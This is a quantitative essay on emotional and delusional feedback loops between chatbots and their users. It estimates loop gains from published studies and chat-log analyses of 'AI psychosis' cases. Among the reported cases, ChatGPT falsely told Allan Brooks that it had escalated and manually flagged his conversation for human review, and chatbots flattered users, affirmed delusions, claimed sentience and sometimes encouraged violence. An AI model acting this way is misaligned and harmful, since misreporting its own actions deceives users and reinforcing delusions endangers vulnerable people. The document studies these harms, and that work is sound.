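In robust control, the branch of the field for uncertain systems, designers look for a setting that works across a whole range of possible values. Suppose researchers know only that *r* is at most 0.8 and *s* lies between 0 and 0.5. The worst case is a persistence of 0.8 + 0.5·m, so any mirroring between 0 and 0.4 keeps every such user's loop stable. At m = 0.3, each turn passes on at most 95% of the distress, so it dies away even if *r* and *s* change at every turn. This answers much of the objection about changing parameters. It also answers much of the objection about averages, because the limit covers each person in the range.

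The method is only as reliable as the range of values it assumes. If some tired users have an *r* of 0.9, the limit falls to 0.2, and if *r* can reach 1, no positive amount of mirroring is safe. The direction of the response matters even more. Some people find soothing replies patronising and get angrier, which makes *s* negative. With *r* = 0.8 and *s* = −0.5, a calming chatbot with *m* = −0.5 raises persistence to 1.05, so replies meant to reduce distress make it grow. If a developer does not know which way a user will react, the safest setting is *m* = 0, where the chatbot keeps an even tone whatever the user's mood but can still respond to what the user says.

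Measurement error, changing parameters and differences between people therefore rule out precise stability margins but still allow cautious limits. The identification problem could invalidate the whole approach, because if most users resemble B, there is no emotional loop to analyse. The question of targets is an objection to steering people's moods, whether or not the loop exists.

A developer could also use the theory more modestly, to predict only the direction of effects, such as that less mirroring shortens bad spells or that late corrections cause swings. This can become circular if researchers infer the loop gain from the outcome. They could then explain any escalation by a gain above 1 and any settling by a gain below 1, so the theory would fit every result without predicting any. To avoid this, they have to state the direction in advance and then change the chatbot at random. If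 a large trial halved a chatbot's mirroring and users' bad moods lasted just as long, the result would favour the sceptics, at least for that chatbot and those users.

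## How strongly emotion passes between users and chatbots

To estimate a loop gain, researchers need to know the chatbot's mirroring (*m*), the user's sensitivity to its tone (*s*) and the user's carry-over of mood (*r*). Several studies have measured one or two of these, mostly in exchanges lasting a few minutes. Many report tiny p-values, which mean that chance alone would rarely produce such a result. But stability depends on how large an effect is, and a p-value doesn't measure that, since even a trivial effect will have a tiny p-value in a big enough sample.

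### Contagion on Facebook

The best-known experiment on how emotion spreads through text studied Facebook users rather than chatbot users. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) changed which of their friends' posts 689,003 people saw for one week in January 2012. They hid a share of the posts containing positive words from some users, and a share of those containing negative words from others. The share ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the user's ID number. Control groups had a similar number of posts hidden at random. The researchers counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

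When the software hid positive posts, the share of positive words in users' own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts lowered negative words by 0.07 points and raised positive ones by 0.06. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. At that size, a random person from the group that saw fewer positive posts would have used fewer positive words than a random person from its control group about 50.6% of the time.

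Positive words made up 3.6% of everything users wrote, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points is a drop of about 3% in their use of positive words. The typical user in that group had roughly half of the positive posts hidden from their feed. Dividing the first proportional change by the second gives a transfer of about 0.05. This may be an underestimate, because users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' own pages and the posts weren't addressed to them.

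Mood is also hard to infer from word counts. The software treated a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, so a post saying "not happy" would count as positive. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back good news out of tact, without feeling any worse. Kramer and colleagues argue that people weren't only mimicking what they read, because hiding negative posts also led them to use more positive words. But that effect was only 0.008 standard deviations, and a change in what people thought was polite to post could explain it as well as a change in mood.

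*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rainfall as a natural experiment, since rain in one city affects the posts of people there but should affect friends in dry cities only through what they read. For each person whom rain affected directly, it altered the emotional expression of one to two others. This larger figure is compatible with the small numbers above because it adds up the effects on all of a person's friends. If someone has 150 friends and each shifts by 1% of the original change, the total is 1.5 times the original change. A chat has only one listener, so the relevant figure is the effect on a single person.

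The Facebook experiment also provoked an outcry. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had properly reviewed the ethics. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that one of the researchers received hundreds of emails from concerned members of the public, and that both Facebook and the lead author apologised. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, defended the decision to publish on the grounds that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects. Verma was still concerned that Facebook might not have let people consent or opt out. Covertly changing the tone of a chatbot that people confide in would be harder to defend.

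### Learning a bias from a machine

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to a machine and then to other people. They showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The researchers trained an image classifier on the participants' answers, then had 50 new people do the same task and showed them the classifier's answer after they gave their own.

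| Stage | Sets judged "more sad" (correct answer: 50%) |
|---|---|
| First group, judging alone | 53.1% |
| AI trained on the first group's answers | 65.3% |
| New group, before seeing the AI's answers | 49.9% |
| New group, average while working with the AI | 56.3% |
| New group, last block of trials with the AI | 61.4% |

The AI's bias was five times that of the people it learned from because their answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained the AI on accurate answers with a 3% bias, it reproduced the 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it classified every set as sad, since the bias was the only pattern it could learn.

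The new participants took on about 42% of the AI's bias on average and 75% by the last block. Five times 0.75 is about 3.7, so passing once from people through the AI to other people multiplied the bias by well over the threshold of 1. No other study discussed here measured a gain that high.

The amplification happened in training, which belongs to the slowest loop, and the researchers went round that loop only once, so it is not the gain of a conversation. During the session, the AI's answers depended on the faces and not on anything the participant said. In the two-equation model, this is a constant push, like the baseline tone *p*, rather than mirroring. The starting bias also shrank with practice. The first group called 56.7% of sets sad in the opening block and 51.9% afterwards. Participants were also judging whether strangers looked sad, which is different from feeling sad themselves.

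The experiment is more informative about what makes people susceptible. The new participants' bias did not grow when other people's judgements replaced the AI's. Participants switched their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, but in only 17% when the researchers described the same AI as a human. Reminding users that a chatbot is a machine might therefore raise *s*, at least for tasks at which people expect machines to do well. Susceptibility can also be helpful. In a related task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm improved people's judgement as much as a biased one distorted it. Participants underestimated the biased algorithm's influence.

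### From user to chatbot

The largest set of measurements of how chatbots respond to users' emotions comes from companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected over 30,000 conversations that people had posted as screenshots on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. Software scored each message from 0 to 1 on eight emotions. The researchers then estimated how much a chatbot's score on each emotion rose when the user's previous message scored higher on that emotion.

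| Emotion | Slope of reply on user's message | Chatbot's average, compared with user's |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.333 | Higher |
| Love | 0.308 | No clear difference |
| Optimism | 0.191 | Higher |
| Sadness | 0.166 | Higher |
| Disgust | 0.118 | Lower |
| Anger | 0.113 | Lower |
| Fear | 0.089 | No clear difference |
| Surprise | 0.068 | No clear difference |

All eight slopes are statistically significant and well below 1. If one user's message scores 0.5 higher than another's on anger, the reply will score about 0.06 higher. Emotional differences between users' messages are therefore smaller in the replies, which does not fit Chu and colleagues' claim that chatbots "amplify" emotional signals. As part of their evidence, they report that after a user's message first scored above 0.5 on some emotion, the reply scored above the chatbot's usual level. This shows that the chatbots responded,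 but not that they responded more strongly than the user. "Weak mirroring" would be a better description for anger, and "moderate mirroring" for joy.

The slopes may understate the response. Errors in the scores bias the slopes towards zero, and a chatbot that answers anger with fear or sadness will hardly affect the anger slope. The sample is also unusual. Users chose what to post, often because it was funny or shocking, and software rated at least one message as extremely harmful in 27% of the conversations. The median exchange had five turns, counting both parties, which is too short to reveal slow escalation.

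The word "amplify" fits violent and abusive role-play better. A language model classified the chatbots as playing along with extreme messages from users in roughly 60 to 70% of sexual and violent cases and 45% of harassment cases. Its classifications matched those of human reviewers only 61% of the time. The researchers also recorded the turn at which each party first used extreme language. Users had the higher count on the first turn, but over the first four turns combined, the counts for violence were 1,909 for chatbots and 1,476 for users. The gap is partly because the screenshots contain more chatbot messages than user messages. Still, a chatbot may contribute violent content of its own in role-play, which a slope for anger does not measure.

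If mirroring grew stronger as a conversation went on, a slope from short exchanges would be misleading. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) tested something similar for wording instead of emotion, using WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. It reports no consistent trend across eight languages in how closely models matched their users from one turn to the next. In four languages, neither of two measures changed significantly, and in the other four the significant changes went in both directions.

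### Anger, blame and praise

Chu and colleagues could only observe what users wrote, but Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, told participants which emotion to express. Participants used GPT-4o to write a public statement for a toy company in trouble, then asked it to improve the statement while expressing praise, anger, blame or no emotion. Raters who did not know the condition scored the improvement from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.70 after praise, 3.53 after anger, 3.32 after blame and 2.84 after neutral requests. Only the praise and anger scores differed significantly from the neutral score.

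These scores measure quality, not tone, so they don't give a value for *m*. They suggest that emotional intensity can matter more than direction, since praise and anger both helped. A straight-line model in which praise and anger have opposite effects could not reproduce that. The result is tentative because the researchers excluded about a third of the 200 participants, mostly for not following instructions.

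In a second task, participants asked GPT-4o whether the company should warn customers at the risk of collapse. The paper's abstract and results section give conflicting accounts of what happened. According to the abstract, anger made the chatbot put less weight on corporate interests, and blame made it put more on the public interest. According to the results section, anger reduced the weight on the public interest, and blame reduced the weight on corporate interests. The overall tests narrowly missed significance, so these results are weak evidence for either version.

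Finally, participants wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a safety test. Emails from people who had blamed the chatbot scored 2.21 out of 5 for negative emotion, compared with 1.38 from people who had praised it. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, far larger than any effect in the Facebook experiment. But Bernays and colleagues do not report a difference from the neutral group, so blame may have made people harsher or praise may have made them kinder. The effect also may not have come from the chatbot, because people who had just spent several minutes writing reproaches may have carried on in the same tone. That would be self-influence, which belongs in *r* rather than *s*.

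Emotional conversations also tend to be longer than neutral ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of emotion from that of length. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) separates them by giving six commercial models the same facts in a single message, over several neutral turns, or over the same number of turns with expressions of burnout, loneliness and desperation. The two longer versions differ only in emotion. The paper studies whether models endorse hasty decisions, but scoring the tone of the replies in the same design would give a good estimate of *m*.

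### From chatbot to user

The most useful study of the whole loop measured influence in both directions. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had 334 people hold three five-minute conversations with GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24, on topics ranging from gratitude to hurt feelings. Another 193 people wrote about the same topics without a chatbot, for one minute per topic. Everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 100 after each topic, and a separate copy of GPT-4 scored the text's sentiment from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive).

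People were happier after chatting than after journaling, especially when the topic was painful. After adjusting for depression, age, gender and education, chatters rated their happiness about 18 points higher than journal writers when the topic was hurt feelings, but no higher when it was gratitude. The chatbot may not account for all of this large difference. Chatters rated their happiness about five minutes after starting on a painful subject, and journal writers after about one minute, so the chatters had more time to recover on their own. Heffner and colleagues assigned topics at random but do not describe assigning people at random to the two groups. The chatters were eight years older on average, and 43% of them were women, compared with 62% of the journal writers.

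Across conversations, the chatbot's average tone followed the user's according to this line:

chatbot's tone = 3.90 + 0.59 × user's tone

A user at 3 would get replies averaging about 5.7, and a user at 8 would get 8.6. The two tones are equal only at 9.5, so almost everyone got replies warmer than what they had written. In terms of the two-equation model, this chatbot combined mirroring with a soothing baseline. Heffner and colleagues had told it to be "empathic and therapeutic", which helps to explain the warmth. The offset also varies between models. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that chat written by language models was more positive than human chat, but less so for o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, two models that reason before they answer.

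The slope of 0.59 compares whole conversations, so it is not a turn-by-turn *m*. Suppose the chatbot chose its tone from the topic alone, at 8 for gratitude and 5 for hurt feelings, while users averaged 8 and 3. The slope would be 3/5, or 0.6, even though the chatbot ignored every change of mood within a conversation. Heffner and colleagues also found positive slopes within each topic, so topic cannot be the whole explanation, but people's stories about the same topic also differ. An average also mixes both directions of influence, since a chatbot that cheers its user up raises the user's average as well as its own.

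For the turn-by-turn picture, the researchers predicted each party's tone from both parties' previous messages.

| Influence | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| User's earlier tone on user's next message | 0.21 |
| Chatbot's earlier tone on user's next message | 0.35 |
| User's earlier tone on chatbot's next message | 0.35 |
| Chatbot's earlier tone on chatbot's next message | 0.18 |

The last row is the path that the two-equation model left out. It enters the loop gain in the same way as the user's own carry-over:

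loop gain = (0.35 × 0.35) / ((1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.18)) = 0.19

With these coefficients, a disturbance in tone would halve in roughly one exchange. The chatbot's influence may differ between topics. It accounted for 46% of the explained variation in users' tone on positive topics and 69% on negative ones, so people seem to follow the chatbot more when discussing something painful. The chatbot followed the user less closely on negative topics, which would help to damp distress.

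The changes over time also look like damping towards a set point. Users' tone rose by about 0.94 points per exchange on negative topics and fell by 0.37 on positive ones. But the opening question would produce some of this pattern without any influence from the chatbot, because someone asked to describe a time they felt very low has to begin with a gloomy message, and their next message is likely to be closer to their normal tone. The journal writers wrote only one entry per topic, so they cannot serve as a comparison.

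A user and a chatbot can become more alike in mood while their shared mood intensifies, so growing similarity does not show that the loop is damped. Suppose each party keeps 0.5 of its own tone and adds 0.6 of the other's. Any gap between them shrinks to a tenth of its size each turn, while the mood they share grows by 10%. In *Don't Get Too Excited*, Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) found that the gap narrowed when two copies of a model began a conversation in opposite moods. After 20 rounds, the gap in positivity between a very cheerful and a very unhappy Llama 3.2 had shrunk from 2.0 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale. With Mistral, it shrank only from 1.9 to 1.4. The Llama pair ended up near the cheerful partner's mood, which could not have been predicted from the narrowing gap alone.

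The tone of users' messages was also only a rough guide to how they felt. The researchers' best model estimated happiness from the tone of each user's first, middle and last messages, and it was typically off by 23 points out of 100. The first message, which users wrote before the chatbot replied, had the largest weight.

### Trials that set the chatbot's tone

Heffner and colleagues did not vary the chatbot's tone at random, so the 0.35 from chatbot to user could partly reflect the topic of conversation. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 360 people to one of eight chatbots, some optimistic and some pessimistic, that talked with them about giving to charity. People who talked to the pessimistic chatbots felt worse and trusted them less, yet tended to donate more. This is the best evidence here that *s* is above zero. However, a pessimist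 also describes a charity's cause more bleakly than an optimist does, so people may have reacted to the content as well as the tone. Each chatbot also kept the same manner throughout, so the experiment did not test mirroring.

*Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (Brun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot that adjusted its tone to the user's emotion with one that stayed stoic. In the pilot, 30 friends and relatives acted out a computer problem in an assigned mood and asked GPT-3.5 for help. Negative feeling fell from 2.49 to 1.90 on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the two versions. But with about 15 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. Participants trusted the responsive version more, rating it 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for the stoic one. If that result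 holds up, users' ratings could lead developers to build in more mirroring, whether or not it improves users' moods.

Trials without a chatbot-free group can't separate the chatbot's effect from the passage of time. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), people felt more pleasant and calmer after sessions with either of two stress-management chatbots, one of which used data from a wearable device. On a scale from 0 to 1, pleasantness rose by 0.07 with the chatbot that used wearable data and by 0.10 with the one that didn't, and the difference was not significant. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) had 20 people talk to an agent that engaged with negative emotions and then to one that aimed for happiness. None reported sadness beforehand, but three did after the first conversation. After the second, happiness was the most common state.

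People's response to warmth may also have a ceiling. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama 3.1 that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. People found moderately warm versions the most engaging and likeable, and the appeal of the warmer versions faded over the four-week trial. Participants were rating the chatbot, not their own mood, but the results are a reason not to assume that the effects of ordinary warmth grow in proportion when warmth is extreme.

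### The range of short-run gain

Together, these measurements give a rough range. With the coefficients from Heffner and colleagues, the user's total response to chatbot tone, s/(1 − r), is 0.35/0.79 = 0.44. Most rows multiply this by an estimate of the chatbot's response. The last row instead uses 0.75, the share of the AI's bias that people had absorbed by the end of the face experiment.

| Source of the chatbot's response | Chatbot's response | User's total response | Loop gain |
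|---|---|---|---|
| Anger slope, Chu and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Joy slope, Chu and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Turn-by-turn, Heffner and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Whole-conversation slope, Heffner and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| The same slope, with the response from Glickman and Sharot | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

(The turn-by-turn figure of 0.43 is 0.35/0.82, which includes the chatbot's own carry-over.)

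The rows mix different scales and kinds of emotion, so the second decimal place means little. But all the gains are below 1, and below the 0.6 of the illustrative user and chatbot. Measurement error could make the loop look weaker than it is. If random error made up 30% of the variation in sentiment scores, a simple correction would divide each turn-by-turn coefficient by 0.7, raising the gain from 0.19 to about 0.48. The gain would reach 1 if error made up about 45%. That much error is possible, because GPT-4 scored each message without seeing the rest of the conversation. But shared causes, such as the topic, could make the coefficients too large.

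A short-run gain of about 0.05 to 0.5 therefore seems most reasonable for an average user in a brief chat. In this range, a chatbot can prolong a bad mood or shift the level at which it settles, but the mood will not intensify without limit. Most of the estimates are based on GPT-4 and companion apps from 2022 to early 2024, and later models may mirror users' emotions more or less strongly.

The margin depends heavily on carry-over, which short chats measure poorly. If each party still responds to the other with a coefficient of 0.35, a user talking to the same chatbot would have to carry over 85% of their own tone from one message to the next, instead of 21%, for the gain to reach 1. If both parties carried over more of their tone, 65% each would be enough. People who brood, and chatbots that reread a long history of their own replies, could plausibly come closer to 65% than the participants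 in a five-minute conversation.

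## Who drives escalation in long conversations

The loop gains estimated for short chats were all below 1, but most of the harm reported in the press came from conversations that lasted days or weeks. That harm involved false beliefs more than moods. Dohnány and colleagues explain such episodes by mutual reinforcement between user and chatbot. The rival explanation is that the user was already becoming ill and the chatbot only supplied the subject matter. If so, most of these users resemble user B in the earlier example, whose distress followed the same course whatever the chatbot's tone, and there is no feedback loop to damp.

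### The illness as the cause

In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), suggests that heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of mental illness, although it might also trigger an illness or worsen one. He compares it to the behavior of a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, where the showers are a symptom of the mania, not a cause.

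The idea that the person's illness drives the escalation fits the transcripts well. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps less, writes more and has grander ideas each day. A chatbot that mirrors those messages will sound grander each day too. The transcript would look like mutual escalation even if the illness alone were driving it, and the person might have been hospitalized even if they had been writing in a notebook instead.

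The history of delusions also supports this view. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long worked books, films and music into their delusions, and have believed that radio and television were sending them messages. The review *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes more recent patients, studied by Burns and colleagues, who felt that their smartphones or social media were reading their thoughts. People form delusions about whatever technology is around, so chatbots would have started to appear in delusions after 2022 even if chatbots were harmless.

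One of the first cases in the medical literature gives this account some support. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta et al., 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. She had no history of psychosis, but she had depression and anxiety, took a prescribed stimulant and had just gone 36 hours without proper sleep. She asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him, but then listed traces of his online life and told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. She was in a psychiatric hospital within hours.

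Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication. Three months later she was off the medication, back on the stimulant and short of sleep after air travel, and she again believed she was in contact with her brother. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues note that this second episode arose largely without encouragement from the chatbot, which supports the view that its role was coincidental. Yet they conclude from the logs that it helped form the delusions in the first episode. Both can be true, because a delusion may need less encouragement to return than to form. The second episode is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened the first time without a chatbot.

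The comparison with radio is also incomplete, because a broadcast does not depend on what the listener has just said. Radio's mirroring, *m*, is therefore zero in the two-equation model. A broadcast can push a listener in one direction, but it cannot return the listener's own ideas in a stronger form. Carlbring and Andersson accept that a chatbot's interactivity makes the risk more serious. Their history shows that delusions incorporate new technology, but it can't show that a technology that responds to its user is as harmless as one that doesn't.

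A middle position is that the user and the chatbot both contribute to escalation. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon, 2025) applies the stress-vulnerability model, in which psychosis appears when stress exceeds what a vulnerable person can adapt to. A chatbot available all night can keep a user from sleeping and take the place of people who would have disagreed. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports a case that fits this pattern. Drugs had induced the man's mania, and the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. In the loop model, the user's carry-over is already high in such cases, so modest mirroring could push the gain past 1.

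### How common these episodes are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The first figure amounts to about 560,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

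The real number could be much smaller. OpenAI warned that detecting something so rare means accepting some false positives. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if nobody was ill. The estimate also doesn't identify causes. With so many users, plenty of people will have a psychotic episode while they happen to be using ChatGPT, and the count includes people who became ill years before they opened an account.

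In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched clinical notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. They judged that the chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and brought on new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. In six others, the AI became the object of the delusion.

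These numbers are evidence that illness usually comes first. However, 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use was unremarkable. Chatbots may therefore matter most while an illness is still developing, although doctors may also ask more questions during a first episode. Of the 28 cases, 24 entered the records after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That model was known for flattery, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem also grew over the same period.

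The Vanderbilt and OpenAI figures measure different things, although Bergson and colleagues see theirs as converging with OpenAI's. OpenAI counted signs of psychosis or mania from any cause in a single week, while the Vanderbilt researchers counted patients over more than three years whose doctors happened to record harmful chatbot use. Neither figure measures how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

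### Allan Brooks

For nearly a month in the spring of 2025, Allan Brooks believed that the fate of the world depended on him. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcript of his conversations with ChatGPT, which is over a million words long. ChatGPT told Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to report them to the National Security Agency. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield. When Adler applied OpenAI's own safety tools to the conversations, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

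The end of the episode is especially relevant to who was driving it. By then Brooks had stopped believing and wanted OpenAI to know what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When he doubted this, it said it had also triggered a flag manually, and when he asked for an update some hours later, it said the case was awaiting human review as a serious incident. None of this was true, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such abilities. ChatGPT had started this story itself and kept elaborating on it while Brooks was pushing towards the truth.

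A single transcript cannot show whether Brooks would have developed some other delusion without ChatGPT, or how often the chatbot led rather than followed.

### Nineteen donated histories

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed in this way, and some had already told their stories to journalists. One participant had died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but a few very long ones raised the average to about 82. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

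The team drew up 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient", and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply them to every message. The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages. They ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%, and implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2%. About 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking.

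Some of the patterns look like mirroring. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Claiming sentience goes beyond matching the user's tone because it introduces a new belief. Users also sent 82 messages about harming other people. The chatbot discouraged violence after only 16.7% of these and encouraged it after a third, though the second figure is given as 17% in one passage of the paper.

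Messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the person or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may lead people to use the chatbot more. Existing attachment could also explain the link, because someone already attached to a chatbot will both write more and be more affectionate.

The sample has no comparison group, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. It therefore cannot be used to estimate how often flattery leads to delusion, since equally flattering conversations may have done most other users no harm. In Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Moore describes the chatbots' enthusiasm as potentially destabilising to someone "who is primed for delusion", which is consistent with the person having been vulnerable beforehand.

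### Four pathways of influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion* tries to determine whether chatbots follow users or lead them, which counting messages cannot show. It uses 390,447 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots, drawn from the same project. A language model labelled each message for whether it endorsed a delusion, that is, expressed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. Users endorsed delusions in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs.

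The researchers then modelled the probability that each message would be delusional, given what came before it. The calculation uses log-odds, the scale on which the earlier belief model measured confidence:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + influence of the speaker's own earlier messages + influence of the other party's earlier messages

Each delusional message influences both its own speaker and the other party. The influence on each party then decays by a fixed percentage every time that party takes a turn. The influences of successive messages add up, so a run of messages with small individual effects can produce a strong influence.

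| Pathway | Strength β | Half-life in turns | Effect on the next turn | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.61 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.00 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 4.03 |

The first two columns of numbers come from the paper, and we calculated the last two from its estimates. The total adds up the effect of one message over all later turns. It equals β/(e^λ − 1), where β is the strength and λ is the decay rate. The influence has already shrunk by almost four-fifths when the chatbot next replies, so the strength of 5.68 overstates its effect on that reply.

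A chatbot's own delusional messages affect the conversation as a whole more than the user's do, although the user's have a larger effect on the next reply. With no delusional messages earlier in the conversation, an average chatbot has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion. One delusional message from the user raises that chance to 21% for the next reply, but only to 9% for the reply after. One from the chatbot raises it to 17% for the next reply, then 14%, 12% and 10% for the following three.

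The chatbots' self-influence was also the largest pathway in practice. Averaged over all the chatbots' messages, it added 1.09 to the log-odds of a delusional statement. The users' self-influence added 0.39, the chatbots' influence on users 0.38, and the users' influence on chatbots 0.24. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, self-influence multiplied the odds by more than seven. The researchers compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning by itself after a push. In Brooks's exchange about the report to OpenAI, for example, each false assurance became part of the text from which ChatGPT produced the next.

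### Testing a one-way explanation

The chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next, even after the model accounts for the user's own earlier messages. This suggests that the user's condition does not drive everything. When the researchers removed the three parameters for the pathway from chatbot to user, the model fit the data significantly worse. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 2,988, and chance alone would rarely produce a value above 8.

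That statistic is large in part because there are so many messages. Averaged over about 181,000 user messages, the better fit raises the probability of each observed outcome by only about 0.8%. But the estimated influence is more substantial, with an average of 0.38, which means that the chatbots' earlier messages multiplied the odds of a delusional message from the user by about 1.5.

Prediction does not prove cause, and the logs have another weakness that would favour the two-way model. Suppose a user who believes he has designed a faster-than-light engine writes "I ran it again and it worked." The labelling model may not mark that message as delusional, but it marks the chatbot's reply, which praises the engine. If the user's next message mentions the engine and is marked too, the reply appears to have influenced him, even though he already held the belief. The labels are noisy enough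 for this to matter. A majority of human raters judged about a third of the user messages that the software marked as delusional not to be so. The software also used the three preceding messages when it labelled each one, which could make neighbouring labels agree more than they should.

An experiment would settle the matter, but it would be unethical to induce delusions to run one. A chatbot's influence on itself is easier to test. In the experiment on frustration, researchers hid a model's earlier replies from it, and most of its very frustrated replies disappeared. That experiment tested a different behaviour in a different model, but it makes it more believable that the chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones causally than that they affect the user causally.

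### A loop gain for delusional messages

*The Dynamics of Delusion* does not calculate a loop gain, but we can calculate one from its estimates.

Total effects on log-odds have to be turned into numbers of messages. If a speaker endorses delusions with probability *p*, a small rise in log-odds raises that probability by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, but only about 0.05 when *p* is 5%, because a speaker who almost never says anything delusional is hard to shift. At the average rates in the logs, the factor is 0.13 for users and 0.20 for chatbots. Multiplying each total effect by the factor for the speaker influenced gives the number of further delusional messages that one extra message directly produces:

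| One extra delusional message from | More from the user | More from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| The chatbot | 0.12 | 0.82 |

Each of these messages produces more messages. After a few generations, the number of new messages changes by the same factor each time, whichever party began. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the table. It is a loop gain that covers all four pathways, including those from a speaker back to the same speaker, and its threshold is again 1.

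| Situation | Loop gain, all pathways | Further delusional messages after one from the chatbot | A burst halves in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates (user 5%, chatbot 7%) | 0.29 | 0.4 | 4 exchanges |
| Average rates (user 15.3%, chatbot 28.6%) | 0.90 | 10 | 26 exchanges |
| Average rates, no influence of chatbot on user | 0.82 | 5 | 16 exchanges |
| Average rates, no self-influence of chatbot | 0.47 | 0.3 | 4 exchanges |

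In an ordinary conversation, a stray delusional remark soon disappears. Once such remarks are common, one more from the chatbot is followed by about ten others if the conversation lasts long enough. The gain is still below 1, but only slightly. A median conversation of 14 messages would end well before a burst of delusional remarks had fallen by half.

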